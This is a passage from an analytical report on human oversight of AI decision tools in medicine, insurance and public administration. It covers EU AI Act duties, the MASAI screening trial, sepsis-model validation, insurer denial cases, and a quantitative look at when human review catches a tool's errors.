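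Most participants began by marking the answers themselves and comparing the results. All four groups found this inefficient, and many people felt bored, frustrated or useless. One psychologist knew the task was oversight but said the format of the answers brought back old marking habits. In response, two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button for finishing the whole task. All four grouped or sorted the tests so they could focus on a subset, such as tests with zero or full marks. Three groups wanted to see how certain the AI was, and one participant would have started where it was least confident.

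The workshops recorded what people wanted but did not measure whether any of the mock-ups helped people find more errors, and some of the wishes could do harm. One group designed the AI as a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers, and Faas and colleagues warn that human-like features may increase bias. Checking the AI's least confident outputs first would mean that a mistake it was confident about is checked last or not at all.

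How participants felt about different errors may matter more than the controls they were given. One concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI might have wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. An interface that highlights certain errors can therefore affect how willing overseers are to look for them, as well as how easily they find them. Faas and colleagues drew 12 design considerations from these findings, including variety in the work, feedback on what an intervention achieved, and contact with other overseers.

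### Overrides and logs

The interface also determines how much work an override takes. Suppose the scan software lets the radiologist accept a flag with one click but requires a written reason when she rejects it. With 495 false alarms a year, she would have to write nearly ten justifications a week for correct rejections, and she might start recalling healthy patients to save time. Written reasons are useful because they can show where the tool is weak, but a provider can request them for a sample of all cases, including those where the radiologist agrees with the tool, so that agreeing is not the easier choice.

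An override comes too late if the tool's output has already taken effect. For example, if hiring software has already sent rejection emails based on a ranking, a recruiter who disagrees with the ranking needs a way to reverse the rejections, because correcting the ranking on her screen won't do that.

The logs determine what anyone can reconstruct after a patient is harmed. The patient whose scan the tool did not flag would want to know the scan's score, the cut-off in force that day, the software version, and whether the radiologist had recorded her own finding before or after the output appeared. If the system kept only "no flag", nobody could tell whether the scan fell just below the cut-off or far below it. Logs of overrides, matched with later diagnoses, would also let the provider estimate how often radiologists overturn wrong outputs and how often they overturn right ones, though not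 how closely anybody looked at an image.

### The MASAI trial

A score can also determine how many people read a scan. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists in this group could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

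Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so more detections are not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which come to light after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

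Gommers and colleagues published that result in *The Lancet* in 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The new procedure was no worse by the trial's standard, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

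The trial gives far better evidence than a laboratory experiment can, because it covers software, radiologists and patients together and follows the patients for two years. But its design can't separate the effect of the marks on the images from the effect of sending the riskiest scans to two readers. It also doesn't show that the software could clear scans alone, because a radiologist read every one. The trial used one AI product in one country's screening programme, so a hospital that divided the work the same way with another product could not count on the same results.

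### Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act

EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to make several of these design choices. The first paragraph of Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including with suitable interface tools. The second paragraph requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. A company that can foresee radiologists glancing at unflagged scans therefore has to take that into account.

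Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to implement. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that some systems should have built-in constraints that they cannot override.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". She must be able to:

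- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

Most of the list concerns epistemic access and causal power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The item on automation bias is the weakest, since a professional can know about the bias and still follow a wrong output. The list does not mention the overseer's motives, which a provider can influence but not supply. The fifth paragraph requires the two-person check for certain biometric systems, except when they are used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and the check is disproportionate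 under EU or national law.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply clear instructions. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, circumstances that may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures and explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

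Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor how the deployer operates it. Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the identity of the people who verified a match. It does not expressly require a diagnostic tool to record whether the professional followed its output.

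### Which tools count, and from when

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent assessment under EU product law. Most imaging software would qualify this way, as a medical device, although simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves do not, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. A system can also qualify if its use is on a closed list in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on essential public benefits.

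Software that values houses is not on the list, so Article 14 would usually not apply to a surveyor's valuation tool. It could apply if a lender combined the tool with software that assesses the borrower, because under the European Commission's draft, systems whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person count as one system.

On the Commission's reading, human involvement doesn't change a system's risk class, because classification depends on the intended purpose. The law requires human oversight once a system is classed as high-risk. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a person who clicks "approve". This removes part of the incentive behind Green's objection to oversight policies, at least for uses on the list.

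A narrow exception covers Annex III systems with minor roles, and human involvement can help to show that a role is minor. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains that a system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares material for an assessment. For example, software that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's inputs may qualify. Ranking or scoring applicants goes beyond a procedural task, and a specific recommendation on a case may be too decisive to count as preparation. A system that profiles people cannot qualify.

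The guidelines are not binding. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and consulted on it until July. It had not adopted a final text by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The high-risk rules apply from dates fixed in law, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk through product law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore use software bought in early 2028 for years without Article 14 applying to it.

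MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology, had wanted its products to follow device law alone, but conceded in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had not achieved this. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, provides for the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, with lighter duties under the AI Act, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The duties of the scan tool's provider are therefore less certain than its deadline for meeting them.

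### A draft standard for human oversight

Article 14 sets aims but does not specify the technical means of meeting them. European standards bodies are supposed to do that through harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", and the European Commission notes that authorities would then have to prove that the product does not comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Only the standard on quality management had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

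The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. Its contents, as DIN lists them, go into more detail than the Act. The draft distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review. It also covers the time available to react, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and another on testing for automation bias. The clause on testing could matter most, because the Act requires only that overseers remain aware of the bias, but how strict it will be depends on the final wording.

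### The American test of independent review

In the US, software can fall outside device regulation if a human can check it, which is nearly the opposite of the EU rule. The FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support sets out what a clinician needs to independently review the basis of a recommendation. The software or its labelling should identify the intended users and patients and the medical information it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they are based on and how well the software performed in validation. The clinician should also see the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unusual data.

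The program that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk can meet this standard because a doctor can use the same few facts to judge whether the estimate makes sense. The scan tool does not qualify for the exemption because it is image-analysis software.

The American rule gives companies a reason to make their software easy to check, and the European rule gives them no similar reward. But the American rule depends on what a clinician could review, not on whether clinicians do so in practice or catch errors when they try. Jabbour and colleagues' result with heat maps gives reason to doubt that they do.

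### Testing the tool and the user together

A provider can't establish that radiologists and its software will be safe together by testing each separately. Suppose the tool finds 90 of a hospital's 100 diseased scans, and a radiologist working without it finds 85. These scores don't show how many scans both would miss. If she misses all ten scans that the tool misses, the pair can find at most 90. If she finds all ten, the pair could find all 100.

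These figures also assume that she reads as carefully with the tool as without it and never dismisses a correct flag. If she stops examining unflagged scans, she will catch none of the ten cases the tool misses, however good she is. So a provider can't know that oversight works until it has watched people use the tool.

Such tests are hard to do well. The tool misses one diseased scan in every 1,000 it processes, so a trial with 1,000 ordinary scans would give about one chance to see whether a radiologist catches a miss. There were only 175 interval cancers among the 106,000 women in MASAI. Testers usually save time by filling the set with diseased scans, but readers who see disease every few minutes may search harder than they would in routine work. A provider could instead include a few diseased scans that the tool is known to have missed in realistic sessions, with the readers' prior consent,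 and compare different screen designs or cut-offs on the same cases.

The test would show whether oversight can work under the conditions tested. If the radiologists had ten minutes for each scan, the result is weak evidence of how well oversight would work in a hospital that allows three minutes.

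## Putting the tool to work in an organisation

The hospital in the scan example, not the provider, decides how many minutes its radiologists get for each scan. It also decides whether to test the software before using it, who oversees it, how managers react when its overseers overrule it, and when to switch it off.

### What Article 26 requires

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26* of the AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the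 authorities without undue delay.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendments described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) moved them to 2027 and 2028, the same dates as the provider's duties. The campaign group ECNL, in *AI Omnibus*, opposed the delay and expects providers to rush non-compliant systems to market before the new dates.

Competence, training and authority cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access and causal power. But Article 26 doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could assign a well-trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the tool, but give her only 20 seconds per scan. A regulator might argue that she lacks the "necessary support", but the article doesn't define the phrase.

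Proof of compliance is another weak point. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often assume an organisational chart is enough to show who oversees a system. The chart names the person responsible but doesn't show whether that person has ever overruled the tool or knows how to.

The article also requires deployers to keep the system logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For cancer screening, that should mean years. If a patient learns a year after her scan that it showed disease, a hospital that kept the logs for only six months may have deleted the record of what the software did.

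### Whether to buy

Before buying the scan tool, the hospital needs to know how many of its 100 diseased scans its radiologists already identify, because that limits how many more the tool can add. It won't find this figure in a brochure. If the radiologists find 95, the tool can add at most five cases, along with 495 false alarms. If they find 80, it might add as many as 20.

Some deployers will also have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to describe:

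- the processes in which they will use the system;
- how long and how often they will use it;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- how they will carry out human oversight;
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer must send the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. Since July 2026 the article has allowed the deployer to reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

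Article 27, which requires an assessment, covers far fewer deployers than Article 26. It applies only to systems on the Annex III list, and mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services. Deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems must also carry out the assessment.

| Deployer and tool | Article 26 | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, imaging software | Yes, from August 2028 | No, because the software is high-risk as a medical device |
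| Surveying firm, house-valuation software | Usually no | Usually no |
| Welfare office, software that assesses eligibility for benefits | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes |
| Private employer, software that ranks applicants | Yes, from December 2027 | No, unless it provides public services |
| Bank, software that scores borrowers | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes |

Even specialists read the article more broadly than this. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) treat the assessment as mandatory for every high-risk tool. Under the wording of Article 27, a public hospital would need one for software that prioritises emergency patients, which is on the list, but not for software that looks for cancer. Device law requires a safety assessment of imaging software, but that assessment can't show how a particular hospital will staff its reading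 room, so a hospital would be sensible to answer the Article 27 questions anyway.

### Testing on local cases

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why a deployer shouldn't rely on a provider's figures. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built the model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before independent researchers published a thorough test.

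Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis but still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right.

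Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data. The old results therefore don't apply to the current product, but Epic's reply and its new advice strengthen the case for local testing.

A tool's measured accuracy also depends on when its predictions are made. A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), found that Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have drawn on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which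 made it look accurate even when its predictions added little to what they knew. A hospital should therefore test a tool using only the information available when the professional would use its output.

The number of cases a local test needs depends on how common the disease is among them. Dennstädt and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre that runs 100 past cases through a treatment-recommendation tool. That may be enough when every patient has cancer, but 100 ordinary scans at the invented hospital would include only one with disease. Even 1,000 scans would include about ten. If the tool found nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and nearly 100%.

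The hospital would do better to collect all 100 diseased scans from the previous year and add a random sample of healthy ones. If the tool found 90 of the 100, the plausible range would narrow to between 82% and 95%. Cases that the radiologists missed, and that no later diagnosis has yet revealed, would still count as healthy in the hospital's records. If the tool correctly flagged one of these scans, the test would record a false alarm.

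### The hours available

Reading 10,000 scans a year at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If the hospital buys the tool to save money and budgets only 250 hours, the radiologists have an average of 90 seconds per scan.

They could divide it differently. In the earlier comparison of cut-offs, the 698 scans scoring just below the present cut-off included five of the ten missed cases. The hospital can use that information only if the software displays its scores.

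| How the hospital uses 250 hours | Time per flagged scan | Time per unflagged scan | Missed cases that get six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for all | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 0 of 10 |
| Six minutes for flagged scans | 6 minutes | 73 seconds | 0 of 10 |
| Six minutes for flagged scans and the 698 just below the cut-off | 6 minutes | 6 minutes for 698, 50 seconds for 8,717 | 5 of 10 |
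| Six minutes for flagged scans and a random sample of the rest | 6 minutes | 6 minutes for 1,915, none for 7,500 | about 2 of 10 |

The third plan looks best for the ten patients, although a radiologist given six minutes may still miss the disease. It also leaves only 50 seconds each for 8,717 scans, five of which show disease. No plan gives every scan the time the hospital considered necessary before it bought the tool. Radiologists could have used the 750 hours saved to catch the tool's mistakes, so a business case that counts the saving should also count the lost checks. The MASAI trial instead saved time mostly by removing the second reader.

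The best-known real example of reviewers having too little time comes from health insurance. In March 2023 the US news organisation ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system that the insurer Cigna used to review claims. According to the summary in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in about ten seconds, which suggests that doctors signed batches without looking at each file.

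If that account is right, the doctors' review was nominal, because they had formal authority but no realistic chance of noticing a wrong denial. This happened without sophisticated AI. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. The dispute is still in court. On 30 October 2026, patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

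### A score without its reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used software to score benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why the software had scored an application as high-risk.

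An official who knows that a score reflects, say, a gap in the childcare invoices can ask for the missing invoice and close the case. If she isn't given the reason, she has to search the whole file for a problem that the score has already led her to expect. She also can't tell when the reason is a bad one, such as non-Dutch nationality, which the software treated as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection regulator found this practice unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

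The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, often demanding large repayments for minor mistakes, and the government resigned in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause. Not every case began with a risk score, and the authority read the law so strictly that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error. An official who had seen that nationality raised the score would still have needed the power to disregard the score and managers who wanted her to use that power.

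Training can teach professionals where a tool tends to fail, but it can't supply information the tool doesn't show. It is also unclear how well training works. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter points out that judges have extensive legal training, but there is little research on what improves their judgement of AI advice. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the 2026 amendments softened the AI Act's general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so EU law may now put less pressure on employers to provide training.

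A hospital could at least use its own test results to train its radiologists. Dennstädt and colleagues suggest having staff practise on cases in which the tool is known to fail, and warning them about patient groups for whom it may be less accurate. In the scan example, the hospital would show radiologists some of the diseased scans that the tool did not flag during local testing.

### What happens to people who overrule the tool

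The EDPS notes that people may follow a recommendation because they fear the consequences if they reject it and it later proves correct. Even managers who allow staff to override the tool can increase that fear if they treat a high override rate as a sign of carelessness or resistance. In the scan example, 85% of flags are false alarms, so a radiologist who does her job perfectly will reject 85% of them. A manager who held that rate against her would be pushing her to recall healthy patients.

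A US lawsuit concerns a stronger kind of pressure. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, developed nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

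The newsletter also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline. Such a target would defeat oversight even if every employee were well trained and formally free to disagree with the software. If it applied to the average across patients, an employee who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten others to meet it.

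UnitedHealth disputes the central claim. A spokesperson for its Optum business said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later in the case. The surviving legal claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that US law implies in contracts. They rest on the insurer's documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. Unlike the patient in the scan example, the plaintiffs have a contract with the organisation that used the tool.

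The same order required UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence needed to judge its oversight. This evidence covers how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations, whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, and how its internal AI Review Board assessed nH Predict. The company doesn't have to disclose the tool's source code or data. The personnel records may well reveal more about oversight than the code would, since the code can't show what happened to an employee who disagreed.

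The court cited a US Senate investigation which reported that the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the software caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong. The widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from the complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

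In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of a class and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The docket kept by Georgetown Law lists four further scheduling orders in August and September, so those dates may have changed.

### Colleagues around the tool

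Encouraging staff to heed a tool can also improve care, a study in Kenya suggests. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, carried out the study with Penda. The software, AI Consult, checked clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking a possible serious error. Some clinicians saw the signals, while for others the software ran in the background with the signals hidden.

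Making the tool available had little effect at first. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red signal unresolved. Penda then began what the study calls active deployment. Respected colleagues explained the tool and helped others use it, managers measured how clinicians responded to the signals, and the company recognised those who used it well. That share fell to about 20% among clinicians who could see the signals and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

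That measure alone would show only that clinicians had learned to meet the software's criteria, so the study also had independent physicians rate a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI's involvement is a further reason to want independent confirmation. PATH, a non-profit health organisation, has since set up a randomised trial to measure patients' outcomes.

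Penda and, if the allegations are true, naviHealth both tracked whether staff went along with a tool. But Penda's clinicians could keep their decision after considering a warning, and the study checked the results against outside doctors' judgement. The reported naviHealth target rewarded agreement with a number and had no such check. An organisation that wants staff to use a tool should therefore reward them for responding to its warnings, including when they give reasons for rejecting them, and test separately whether their decisions have improved.

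The role of respected colleagues at Penda fits the argument of Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the relationship between one professional and one system. She begins with research finding that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing comes from interaction as well as individual knowledge. If that is so, the ability to catch a tool's mistakes must also develop through contact with colleagues, the tool's developers and the people whom the decisions affect. AI can weaken those contacts. A radiologist who sees a precise-looking score may no longer ask a colleague for an opinion, and both then lose a chance to learn.

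Five radiologists who discuss their missed cases every month might notice that a tool has begun to miss a certain kind of tumour. A developer who watches them work may discover that they never open the window that displays the tool's score.

Banks's essay argues from theory and doesn't measure whether relationships matter more than the person at the screen. The Penda study can't settle this either, because peer support began at the same time as measurement and recognition. Relationships can also make oversight worse. The staff who processed Robodebt notices had colleagues and managers too, and the organisation taught them to meet targets. Talking with colleagues also won't give a radiologist who has 90 seconds the four and a half more minutes the work needs. A fair test would give several departments the same tool and the same time per case, arrange regular case discussions in half of them,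 and compare how many of the tool's errors each half caught.

### The surveyors' rules

Professional bodies can regulate the use of tools that the AI Act leaves out, such as most house-valuation software. The RICS standard binds RICS members and the firms RICS regulates. It requires surveyors to understand the limitations of the systems they use, including the risks of bias and wrong outputs, in addition to its rules on written records, questions for suppliers and quarterly reviews. RICS can discipline those who break its rules, but that doesn't compensate a house buyer.

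Most of these duties produce documents, and a firm could complete them all while giving its surveyors too little time to question a figure. The documents still have some practical value, because a firm that has to write down why it trusts an output may discover that it has no reason to, and a later investigator can see what the firm knew when it chose the tool.

The rule on bulk outputs is harder to assess, because the protection it gives depends on the size of the random sample. Suppose that valuation software is seriously wrong about 2% of houses and that a surveyor always recognises a serious error when she checks one. A sample of *n* valuations will include at least one error with probability

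1 − 0.98*ⁿ*

With 50 valuations, the chance is about 64%. It takes about 150 to reach 95%. Finding one error in a sample shows the firm that the software makes mistakes, but it doesn't correct the other wrong valuations. To correct those, the firm would have to look for a pattern, such as errors on houses with extensions, and recheck every similar case.

### Noticing decline and switching off

A tool that passed its local test can become less accurate when the scanners, patients or software change. Software updates are the easiest of these changes to control. Dennstädt and colleagues advise hospitals not to install a new version until they have obtained the revised documentation and checked that the update hasn't harmed performance.

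Other changes may be very hard to detect. The scan tool misses ten cases a year, or an average of 2.5 a quarter. Suppose the hospital decides to investigate whenever it discovers five or more misses in a quarter. If the miss rate stayed the same, chance would still trigger an investigation in about one in nine quarters. If the miss rate doubled, only slightly more than half of quarters would reach five misses. In practice the warning would come even later, because many missed cases surface months after the scan.

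The number of flags wouldn't help much either. If the tool found 80 diseased scans instead of 90, its annual flags would fall from 585 to 575, which nobody would notice. The hospital could keep a fixed set of scans with known diagnoses and run them through the software after every update. But to test a new scanner, the hospital would need fresh images from that scanner, because the old set would give the same results as before.

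Sudden changes are easier to detect. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. Hospital staff noticed the problem and had the authority to act on it.

The duty to suspend a risky system means that someone must be able to switch it off at short notice. Dennstädt and colleagues propose letting a named clinician disable a tool's recommendations immediately while leaving the patient data on display. A hospital should also agree in advance what would trigger that decision, such as a failed test on the fixed set or a cluster of missed cases from one scanner.

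Whether anyone uses the power to switch off the software may still depend on the staffing budget. If the invented hospital has cut its reading time from 1,000 hours a year to 250, it would immediately need about 14 more hours of radiologists' time every week. A manager without those hours has to choose between keeping a tool she no longer trusts and letting unread scans build up.

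## How professionals respond to a tool's advice

A radiologist with the time, training and authority to catch the tool's mistakes may still miss them. She may look less closely at a scan because the software has not flagged it, or dismiss a correct flag because so many earlier ones were false. A hospital that tries to prevent one of these errors can easily cause more of the other.

### Four responses to advice

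Automation bias can lead a professional to act wrongly or to do nothing when she should act. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls these errors of commission and omission. A surveyor makes an error of commission if she signs a software valuation after seeing cracks that make the house worth far less. The radiologist in the scan example made an error of omission if the disease was visible and she would have reported it without the tool. If no careful reader could have seen the disease, the software didn't mislead her. A single case rarely shows whether the tool caused the miss, because she can't read the scan again without knowing the answer.

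Justified reliance means following advice because there is good reason to think it better than one's own judgement. Like automation bias, it will sometimes lead to a wrong decision, so the outcome alone doesn't show which of the two occurred. That depends on the evidence the professional had. Suppose a family doctor who seldom reads heart tracings accepts the reading of a well-tested tool. Her reliance is reasonable even if the reading is wrong. It would not be reasonable if the tool reported a normal heart while her patient had crushing chest pain, because she would then have evidence against the reading.

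People can also trust a tool too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when it had outperformed the human. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect, which *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* calls "rejection bias". Clinicians who receive too many alerts may ignore even the important ones.

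*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) uses the term "selective adherence" for adopting a tool's advice when it matches a stereotype. A caseworker might accept a high fraud score for a claimant from a minority she distrusts, but look for an innocent explanation when someone like herself gets the same score. This is harder to notice than trusting the tool too much or too little in every case, because the two errors can offset each other and leave her override rate looking reasonable.

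### When review reduces missed disease

Whether a reviewer finds more disease than the tool would alone depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the tool's sensitivity, *a* the share of its true flags that the reviewer keeps, and *b* the share of its misses that she recovers. For each diseased scan, the tool alone misses a share 1 − *s*. The reviewer recovers (1 − *s*) × *b*, but loses *s* × (1 − *a*) by dismissing correct flags. Review reduces missed disease only if

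(1 − *s*) × *b* > *s* × (1 − *a*)

In the scan example, the tool correctly flags 90 diseased scans and misses 10. A radiologist who recovers 85% of the misses gains 8.5 cases a year on average. For a net gain, she must lose fewer than 8.5 of the 90 correct flags, which means *a* must be above about 0.906. If she recovers only 40% of the misses, she gains four cases, and *a* must be above about 0.956.

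| How the radiologist reads | *a* | *b* | Diseased scans missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs whatever the tool says | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| Ignores the tool and finds 85% of disease | 0.85 | 0.85 | 15 |
| Keeps nearly all true flags and searches unflagged scans carefully | 0.98 | 0.85 | 3.3 |
| Keeps nearly all true flags but searches unflagged scans less carefully | 0.98 | 0.40 | 7.8 |
| Dismisses one true flag in ten and searches unflagged scans less carefully | 0.90 | 0.40 | 15 |

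A radiologist who ignores the tool therefore misses 15 patients, five more than the tool alone. That figure assumes the scans the tool misses are no harder for her than the others. If they are harder, as seems likely for faint or unusual disease, her *b* will be lower than her overall detection rate.

The table also shows why distrust can do so much harm. Correct flags outnumber misses nine to one, so a fall of one percentage point in *a* does as much harm as a fall of nine points in *b*. As with total errors, a better tool makes the condition stricter. If the tool found 98% of disease, a radiologist who recovered 85% of its misses would have to keep more than 98.3% of its true flags.

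The tool also raises 495 false alarms a year. Suppose the radiologist clears a share *c* of them and wrongly recalls a share *d* of the 9,405 healthy patients whom the tool did not flag. She reduces the total number of false alarms if 495 × *c* is greater than 9,405 × *d*, which means *c* must be more than 19 times *d*. If she clears 80% of the false alarms and wrongly recalls 1% of the unflagged healthy patients, 193 patients get a false alarm instead of 495.

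She could do this and still miss more cases than the tool. With the habits in the table's last row, she would miss five more cases a year than the tool alone and spare 302 patients a false alarm, or about 60 for each additional missed case. Her involvement improves results only if the hospital considers one missed case less bad than 60 false alarms. Most hospitals would probably not accept that tradeoff for cancer, though they might for a harmless condition.

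### Less able or less willing to object

If a radiologist starts to find fewer of the tool's misses, she may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to contradict the software. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating the tool's wrong outputs as the signals an overseer has to detect. The overseer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she identifies, and her false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs she mistakes for wrong ones.

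The usual measure of her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

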